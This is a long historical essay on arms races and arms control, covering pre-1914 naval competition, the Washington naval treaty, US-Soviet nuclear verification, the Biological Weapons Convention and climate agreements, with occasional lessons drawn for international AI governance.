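At the end of 1909 Britain was only one ship ahead of Germany. In 1912 an Admiralty minister told Parliament that Britain and Germany had each launched 13 battleships since the start of 1908 (Hansard, *Battleships Launched*). Britain's wide lead came from the ships it ordered from 1909 onwards.

### The scare of 1909

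*Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) lists two British and four German capital ships for 1908. The German shipyard Schichau had asked for an early contract on a battleship due in 1909, to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. In autumn 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported this ship as an extra one, and British politicians suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. The Conservative opposition and the Navy League, a pressure group, demanded more ships under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Liberal government, which had hoped to spend less on the navy, agreed to start four dreadnoughts and add four more if needed, and eventually ordered all eight.

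British officials could track a German ship once work on it began, but they could not see far ahead. In March 1910 Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), told Parliament that he knew when German yards had laid down four ships but could only assume when the government had ordered them (Hansard 1910). The next day a member asked whether Britain's own information confirmed the completion dates Germany had announced for other ships. The Admiralty replied that nothing could confirm a forecast, so Britain had to accept the official dates (Hansard 1910). Inspectors in the dockyards would not have helped much with this, because the British feared what Germany would build next.

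### Publics, shipyards and war plans

By then many people had reasons to continue the race that had little to do with the balance at sea. Bönker describes how navy leagues, fleet reviews and ship launches turned the competition into a public spectacle, while the arms industries and their allies in politics and the press resisted cuts. War plans added to the fear, as German and British leaders each worried that the other country would strike their fleet without warning. The naval historian Maurer (2014) reports that in the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to ready his ships for a "lightning-fast offensive", but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, held him off.

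British naval spending rose from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £40.42 million in 1910–11, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. Britain raised taxes to pay for it. Germany, which also had to maintain Europe's largest army, found it much harder to raise new revenue.

Winston Churchill, who became First Lord in October 1911, announced a rule that Britain would build two capital ships for every one Germany added to its programme. In Richardson's equations this would be a reaction coefficient of 2, enough to cause a runaway race unless Germany reacted only weakly. Churchill expected the rule to end the race, because he thought Germany would give up once it saw that extra ships only left it further behind.

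### The Haldane mission and the naval holiday

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and to support its acquisition of colonies. Britain wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding. Britain was already winning the race and could keep its lead by continuing to build, so it had little reason to accept Germany's terms.

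The ratio of ships was a smaller obstacle. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships for every three British, which would have given Germany 30 to Britain's 45. Churchill spoke that March of 10 German ships for every 16 British, which would have given Germany 28.

Churchill also proposed a "naval holiday" in that March speech. If Germany skipped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip its five. The plan needed no treaty, since each country could see whether the other had laid a keel. He repeated the offer twice in 1913. In the October version, Britain would drop four ships and save £12 million over three years, while Germany would drop two and save £6 million.

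Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Maurer explains that Germany wanted a political understanding first, and that its ambassador thought the naval competition would look absurd once there was one. Churchill thought that real trust was impossible while the German fleet kept growing. Each government waited for the other to move first. Germany added three battleships to its programme in June 1912, and in February 1914 Churchill told Parliament that German construction had not slowed at all (Hansard, 1914).

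The offer increased suspicion. The country with the larger fleet had made it publicly, and German leaders took it for an attempt to lock in their naval inferiority and stir up opposition within Germany. They had some reason to think so, because Churchill needed to reconcile his own party to naval spending, and by 1914 he expected a German refusal that would help him do it. Many in Britain also disliked the idea. One member of Parliament called Churchill's position "undignified" (Hansard, 1913), and Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought it dangerous to negotiate with such an unscrupulous adversary.

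In May 1914 Churchill drafted an agenda for a possible meeting with Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta. Besides the naval holiday, it included limits on the size of ships, smaller concentrations of warships in home waters, and mutual inspections, which he hoped would reduce the spying that kept both sides suspicious. Inspections would have given the two navies some capacity to coordinate. But the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, blocked the visit and suggested that naval attachés talk first, and war broke out that summer.

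The race was not quite a coordination trap, because the Kaiser and Tirpitz preferred racing to joint restraint on any terms Britain would offer. Bethmann Hollweg, the foreign ministry and the treasury probably preferred restraint. If they had controlled naval policy, credible assurances from Britain might have been enough to secure it. But Tirpitz effectively had a veto and would have resigned rather than accept a shipbuilding holiday. Maurer says Tirpitz also worried about unemployment in the shipyards.

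### A race already won?

When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number, short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted. Bönker considers the race "decided almost as soon as it started", because Britain could outspend Germany and was determined to do so. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army. One side can therefore drop out of a race because it runs short of money, without any agreement or increase in trust between the two sides.

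Historians disagree about how much of Britain's naval building was a reaction to Germany. Bönker writes that scholars of German policy still stress how serious the German challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy play it down. Until well after 1906, France, Russia and the defence of a worldwide empire did more to shape British plans. To the extent that these concerns drove the building, Britain would have kept a large fleet whatever Germany did, and feedback between the two countries explains less of the buildup.

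Bönker also denies that the race caused the decision for war in 1914. In his account, the hostility left by the race reduced the room for diplomacy even after the outcome at sea was clear.

### The Washington treaty

The war eliminated the German fleet, but the United States and Japan were planning large new fleets. Japan's plans included four battleships of 47,500 tons with 18-inch guns. Delegates from five naval powers met in Washington on 12 November 1921 and signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

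| | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Eventual ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The ceilings for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. The powers would reach these levels gradually as they replaced old ships, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years, although Britain could build two and the United States could finish two already begun.

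Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the three countries had to strip their surplus ships of guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and of either their side armour or their engines. They then had another year to sink the ships or break them up. The list of British ships to be scrapped, on ibiblio, includes the *Dreadnought* itself, aged 15, and the *Lion*, aged only nine. In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which it had launched three years earlier. These ships were expensive and slow to replace, so scrapping them was better evidence of restraint than a promise.

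Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the three powers also agreed not to add fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The agreement covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, where three Japanese ships might be a match for five American ones. The restriction on bases eased the security dilemma by making attack harder for both sides. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, it also made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

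Japan's navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, was one of the delegates who signed the Washington Naval Treaty. His German counterpart before the First World War had been the main opponent of any agreement with Britain.

### Counting ships without inspectors

The treaty has no inspection article. Each country had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's tonnage, length, beam and draught. It had to report the measurements again on completion.

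Outsiders could check most of this. Few yards could build a battleship, and the hull stood on a slipway for months before a public launch. The treaty let a country replace a ship after 20 years and lay the new keel after 17, which implies about three years of construction. Rivals would probably have detected an extra ship long before it could fight, which gave them perhaps two years or more to respond.

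Tonnage was harder to check than numbers, because an observer on the quay could count a ship's guns but could not weigh its hull. The negotiators had to agree on what to measure (a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel) and on the size of a ton. These definitions added modestly to coordination capacity, since every later naval agreement could use them. It also helped that a battleship, unlike an AI system, has only one purpose and is hard to mistake for anything else.

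### What Tokyo's cables revealed

Japan first asked for seven tons to every ten American, but on 28 November 1921 Tokyo cabled its delegation that it could accept six, the 5:5:3 ratio, if pressed. The codebreaker Herbert Yardley and his staff had translated the cable by 2 December, according to the US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, now knew that he only had to keep pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later. Under the final ceilings, the difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the maximum size.

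Whether Hughes needed the cable is less clear. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, calls the decrypts of "mixed importance", since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but it credits them with helping to push Japan to its minimum. Yardley's biographer David Kahn believes they gave Hughes the nerve to hold out, though he concedes that the *New York Times* had already revealed that Japan would soften its position. Rhodri Jeffreys-Jones, reviewing the biography in Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (2005), thinks such claims for codebreaking are conjecture and ignore factors such as Japan's strategic maturity.

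The decrypts showed what Japan would accept, but not whether it would comply. After his bureau closed in 1929, Yardley described its work in a book that sold well overseas. The book may have weakened the position of those in Japan who had defended the ratio.

### From battleships to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number a country could build. Navies soon began competing in cruisers of the largest permitted size. When a limit on one weapon pushes competition into another, the effect is called displacement (also the term for a ship's weight). Heavy cruisers particularly attracted Japan's admirals, who regarded them as "semi-capital" ships that could help offset the 60% ratio in battleships, according to a collection of documents from Aberystwyth University. They wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the Americans had.

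President Calvin Coolidge invited the five powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. Britain, the United States and Japan talked for six weeks but failed to agree, mainly because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes while the Americans preferred fewer, larger ones.

A second attempt succeeded in London in 1930. The Americans and British settled their differences in the opening weeks, but satisfying Japan took nearly two more months. The treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and postponed new battleships until after 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

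The shift from battleships to heavy cruisers weakened the Washington treaty but did not cancel its benefits, since a heavy cruiser weighed less than a third as much as the largest permitted battleship. But the shift forced the powers to keep negotiating just to preserve what they had gained. A limit on the computing power used to train AI systems could run into similar problems if developers turned to methods that the limit did not count.

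In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Capacity or exhaustion?

The case for exhaustion is strongest for Britain. Weapons and Warfare describes the treaty as the end of a race that the country "simply could not afford". The British cabinet also overrode its admirals, perhaps because it no longer thought battleships decided wars. On this view, Britain would have had to leave the race for lack of money even without the treaty. This explanation fits Japan and the United States less well, because both gave up ships they had planned or begun.

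Financial relief also doesn't fully explain Britain's later policy. According to the Aberystwyth collection, Britain's main aim in London in 1930 was to preserve a naval regime that entrenched British superiority. That superiority gave Britain a reason to value the agreement apart from any savings, but it was also why Japanese admirals hated it.

The treaty also outlasted the goodwill of 1922. Relations soured badly after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but the battleship limits stayed in force for another five years, and Japan left by openly giving the other powers the two years' notice the treaty required. This is some evidence that the treaty had an effect of its own, although Japan could have been waiting until it was ready to build.

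Some cooperation outlived the limits. Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty in March 1936, and its preamble, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, still provided for exchanging information about naval construction. But these three countries had little to fear from each other. Japan did not sign, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns whose true size it kept secret.

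## Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to agree on controlling nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the Americans had any. They failed, and achieved almost nothing until 1963. Over the next half-century they stopped most kinds of nuclear test, limited their long-range missiles, and let each other's officers inspect their bases. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired.

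### Inspection first or disarmament first

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with control of uranium. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after this system was working and penalties for violations were in place. No country could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted the penalties to be swift because, he warned, a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

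Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first outlaw the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would study how to prevent harmful uses, and the veto would stay.

Either order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made much the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their technical progress and of their uranium,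 and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in the world without knowing whether the Soviets were building one. The Soviets were building one, under a crash programme that Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

The Soviet position on inspection shifted a little. In July Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but does not take them as proof that Stalin wanted an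 agreement. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council.

A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were enough other causes for them to fail anyway. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little to fear in a race. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, better assurances could not have produced an agreement, because the Soviet Union would have raced whatever the Americans did. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

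### The missile crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. The United States proposed a direct link, or hotline, that December. The Soviet government accepted in April 1963, and the two sides signed the agreement in June. The Stanley Center (2020) calls the hotline the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control.

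The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the idea for the hotline to talks about surprise attack in 1954, and draft treaties from early 1962 already had provisions for reducing the risk of accidental war. The link was a teleprinter line and needed no new technology, so the two governments could have built it before the crisis made them willing to.

Washington and Moscow later found other uses for the hotline. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Americans used it to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet in the Mediterranean, according to notes accompanying the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). They used it again during the 1973 war. The two countries also agreed three times to modernise it. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 has a similar purpose, but hotlines do not limit weapons.

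The crisis also gave Moscow a reason to race. The Soviet Union had backed down while it had the weaker nuclear arsenal, and by most estimates that arsenal more than tripled between 1962 and 1970.

### Seismology and the test bans

The will to stop nuclear testing also predated the crisis. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, the American negotiator Alexander Akalovsky recalled large demonstrations against atmospheric tests, especially in England, in 1958. Talks on a ban began that year.

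Aircraft could detect atmospheric tests by collecting radioactive dust, but underground tests looked much like earthquakes. Experts from both blocs concluded in 1958 that a large network of stations could identify at least 90% of underground events the size of a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The unidentified events could lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. The Americans came down to seven inspections, but Khrushchev would accept only three. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records him saying that any more would amount to spying.

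In July 1963 the two countries and Britain put the problem aside, and within a month they had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could check the others without inspectors. Underground testing remained legal and became routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The treaty displaced competition into what it still allowed, as the 1922 naval limits had done with cruisers. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive.

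Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have violated the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Washington and Moscow avoided publicly criticizing each other over these leaks. If relations had been more hostile, either government could have used the leaks as grounds for withdrawing.

The failed talks on a complete test ban also gave governments a reason to fund better seismology. In the 1960s the United States installed standard seismographs in dozens of countries. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. The dispute arose partly because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size.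 In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 treaty with new rules for verification.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. Its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but the treaty has never entered into force. Talks can therefore build the capacity to monitor tests without producing the intended agreement, and that capacity alone does not make governments ratify one.

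### Why openness can be dangerous

If the political scientists Coe and Vaynman are right in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Khrushchev's complaint about spying was more than an excuse. They argue that rivals could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply through an agreement than through an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals seldom do so, because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspections may reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

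In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly try to arm while another monitors it. In each period an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, an agreement deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the reward that state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

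Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1 (the numbers are invented). If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must detect about 11% of the failures. If the chance is 20%, it must detect about 38%. States therefore need closer monitoring of weapons that a rival can build quickly.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitor learns so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons of its own than keep the agreement. Inspections can support a deal only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is below this limit. If openness carried no such danger, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

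Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three groups of cases, which account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. To prove it had nothing to hide, it would have had to let them into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets.

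For the feedback loop, this means that inspection can calm the inspecting state while alarming the one it inspects.

### Satellites, SALT and the ABM Treaty

A state doesn't have to admit inspectors if its rival can check its compliance with an agreement from outside. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. A proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of nuclear delivery vehicles failed, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could reliably count missile silos by then.

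SALT produced two agreements. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. The reasoning behind the treaty was that a country with a good defence might strike first and shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. Fearing this, the enemy would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. Limiting defences gave each side less reason to add missiles.

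The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, and they set up a standing commission to handle complaints. These measures increased coordination capacity. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which it had never finished. A radar of that size took so long to build that the United States had years to respond.

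But the satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The interim agreement limited launchers, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the largest Soviet missile carried up to ten. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of missiles barely changed. Multiple warheads also made a first strike more attractive, because one missile could now destroy several silos. The technology was already under development before SALT, but the negotiators limited only what they could count and left the more dangerous competition in warheads unrestricted.

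In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John D. Maurer (2018) gives another reason for such gaps. Governments negotiate partly to gain an advantage over the other side, as well as to disarm or make war less likely, and he finds all three purposes in the Nixon administration's handling of the ABM Treaty. A government that wants an advantage will try to limit the weapons in which its rival is ahead.

Negotiations also gave governments a reason to build weapons they could offer to give up. The Nixon administration justified its missile defence system as a bargaining chip. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported a long-range cruise missile in 1973 partly for the same purpose, but the Pentagon came to value the missile too much to trade it away. Sometimes the tactic worked. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new missiles in Europe unless the Soviets agreed to limit theirs. It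 began deploying them in 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type. NATO's new missiles therefore intensified the race for several years before they helped to end part of it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

These intermediate-range missiles were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could not reliably count them. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Soviet leaders objected that these would expose their other missiles. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and sensitive industrial processes.

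In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed continuous monitoring at a single factory. A sensor at the gate would identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviets might still hide some violations, but the risk to other secrets was much lower. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided that its military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991.

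Inspection under the INF Treaty left both countries with trained staff and tested procedures, which they used for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. START limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, counted by a formula. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid the warheads' design. By 2023 the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications about their forces.

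The expansion of verification is the best evidence in the nuclear record for the feedback loop. In 1972 the two countries could agree to limit only what satellites could count. By 1991 they had signed a treaty that let each country's inspectors examine the other's missiles, reusing methods from the INF Treaty.

### What brought the numbers down

Estimates of the two arsenals show how late the reductions came.

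| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, the American peak | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1986, the Soviet peak | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 1991, the end of the Cold War | 19,000 | about 30,000 |
| 2026 | over 5,000 | about 5,400 |

The figures for 2026 include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet arsenal grew fivefold between 1967 and 1986, a period that included the hotline's first use, SALT and the ABM Treaty. The rapid decline began only after Gorbachev came to power. In autumn 1991 the American and Soviet presidents promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. A change in Soviet politics, and later the end of the Soviet state, therefore explains much of the decline.

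The same point can be raised against Coe and Vaynman. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments must be open to a deal before its enforcement becomes the main problem. Each may also hold out for better terms. The INF case partly supports the objection. The sensor at the gate made inspection safer, but Soviet factories were no less secret in 1987 than in 1983. Soviet leaders judged the danger of inspection differently because their goals had changed. Vaynman's 2026 book gives politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

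Good political relations do not fully explain the inspections either, since the inspections outlasted the goodwill that had produced them. Inspectors continued to visit Russian and American bases for about six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 the two countries extended New START for five years.

### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian enterprise.

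In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

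This is one of the strongest examples that sceptics of arms control can cite. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep agreements alive. However, while the Soviets were still running the biological programme, they complied with the INF Treaty, under which cheating was easier to detect, and destroyed the missiles it covered in front of American inspectors.

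Inspections might not have been enough to expose the programme, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, including private ones. The arrangement broke down within a few years, partly over access to Russian military laboratories and Western pharmaceutical companies. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, but here commercial secrets were at stake as well as military ones.

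### How the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russian leaders had no proof that the American defences would stay small, and Vladimir Putin later presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to them.

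Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Some American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the types it banned.

New START lasted longer, but its inspections never resumed after the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States could still count silos by satellite, but it could no longer send inspectors to count the warheads on a missile.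 In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*. That October Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons immediately, according to RTVI's *Трамп*. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their first three-way summit. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but announced no limits. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that a mutual limit would be "very hard" to negotiate.

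China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, since it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each. It has also proposed that nuclear powers promise not to use their weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. As in 1946, the side with fewer weapons wants disarmament first, and the side with more wants limits that also bind its rival.

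A third nuclear power also makes parity harder to define. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, and each of them insisted on matching the United States, no set of equal limits could satisfy all three. The old inspection methods are still documented, but each year fewer officers have experience using them.

### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed mostly by private companies, and is hard for outsiders to detect. Hatz argues that the analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, shows which policies failed and why, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, but it is a poor basis for copying an institution.

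The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is often cited as a warning for AI because the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that a rival will reject any AI agreement that seems to lock in another country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before they hold similar views of what stability requires.

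Jeffrey Ding, also in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. The United States could share simple ideas without much trust, but sharing complex systems required close technical cooperation, which risked exposing secrets. AI laboratories could face the same obstacle in sharing safety methods that depend on details of their models.

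How far this history applies to AI depends partly on what can be counted. A data centre may be as visible from space as a missile silo, but satellite images don't show what its chips are computing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dual-use problem and places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of it.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on the single case of 1946 and list differences that would make an AI agreement harder. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the dangers of AI are more disputed. Additional nuclear weapons also add much less value once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. Such a country can misjudge its rival's arsenal by a few hundred warheads and still be safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage, so a state that holds back may have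 much less room for error.

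## Ozone and climate agreements

Russia abandoned START II the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but no country has followed the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, which it left in January 2026. Governments usually break arms agreements because they hope to get ahead of a rival or fear falling behind one. The motive for breaking a climate agreement is mostly what economists call free-riding, in which a government avoids the expense of cutting emissions while it benefits from other countries' cuts.

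### How free-riding differs from racing

Everyone shares the ozone layer and the climate, so a country gains from other countries' efforts to protect them whether or not it makes any itself. Barrett (1999) groups both with tuna fishing and Black Sea pollution as problems that, in their simplest form, resemble a prisoner's dilemma. An AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma too, but one party's cheating can harm the others more. If one country in a hundred secretly keeps burning coal, the planet warms slightly more and the others lose little, whereas if one state secretly builds far more capable AI, the others may lose the security they joined the agreement to protect.

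Climate negotiators can tolerate national emissions figures that arrive a year or two late. They also face little of the security dilemma, because a country that builds wind farms doesn't threaten its neighbours. The fears that do arise are mainly about trade. Steelmakers in a country that taxes carbon, for example, worry about losing customers to steelmakers in a country that doesn't.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

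No outside authority can make a country join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much countries can achieve under that condition. In a simple version of the argument, with invented numbers, each country can make an emissions cut that costs it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1.

A country that cuts alone pays 2.5 for a benefit of 1, so it loses 1.5. If three countries sign an agreement to cut, each pays 2.5 for a benefit of 3 and gains 0.5. If one of them leaves, the other two would each be paying 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they stop cutting too. The country that left then gets nothing, instead of the 0.5 it would have gained by staying.

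A fourth signatory would raise each member's gain to 1.5. But any of the four could then leave, knowing that the other three would still gain from continuing, and receive a benefit of 3 without making the cut itself. The agreement therefore stays at three members, however many countries exist. With ten countries, it produces a total gain of 22.5, or 30% of the 75 they would gain if all of them cut. With 100 countries, it produces only 3% of the possible gain.

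Wide participation is possible in this model, but mostly where it achieves little. If the cut cost 9.5, an agreement would need ten members to be worth having. In a ten-country world, every country would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

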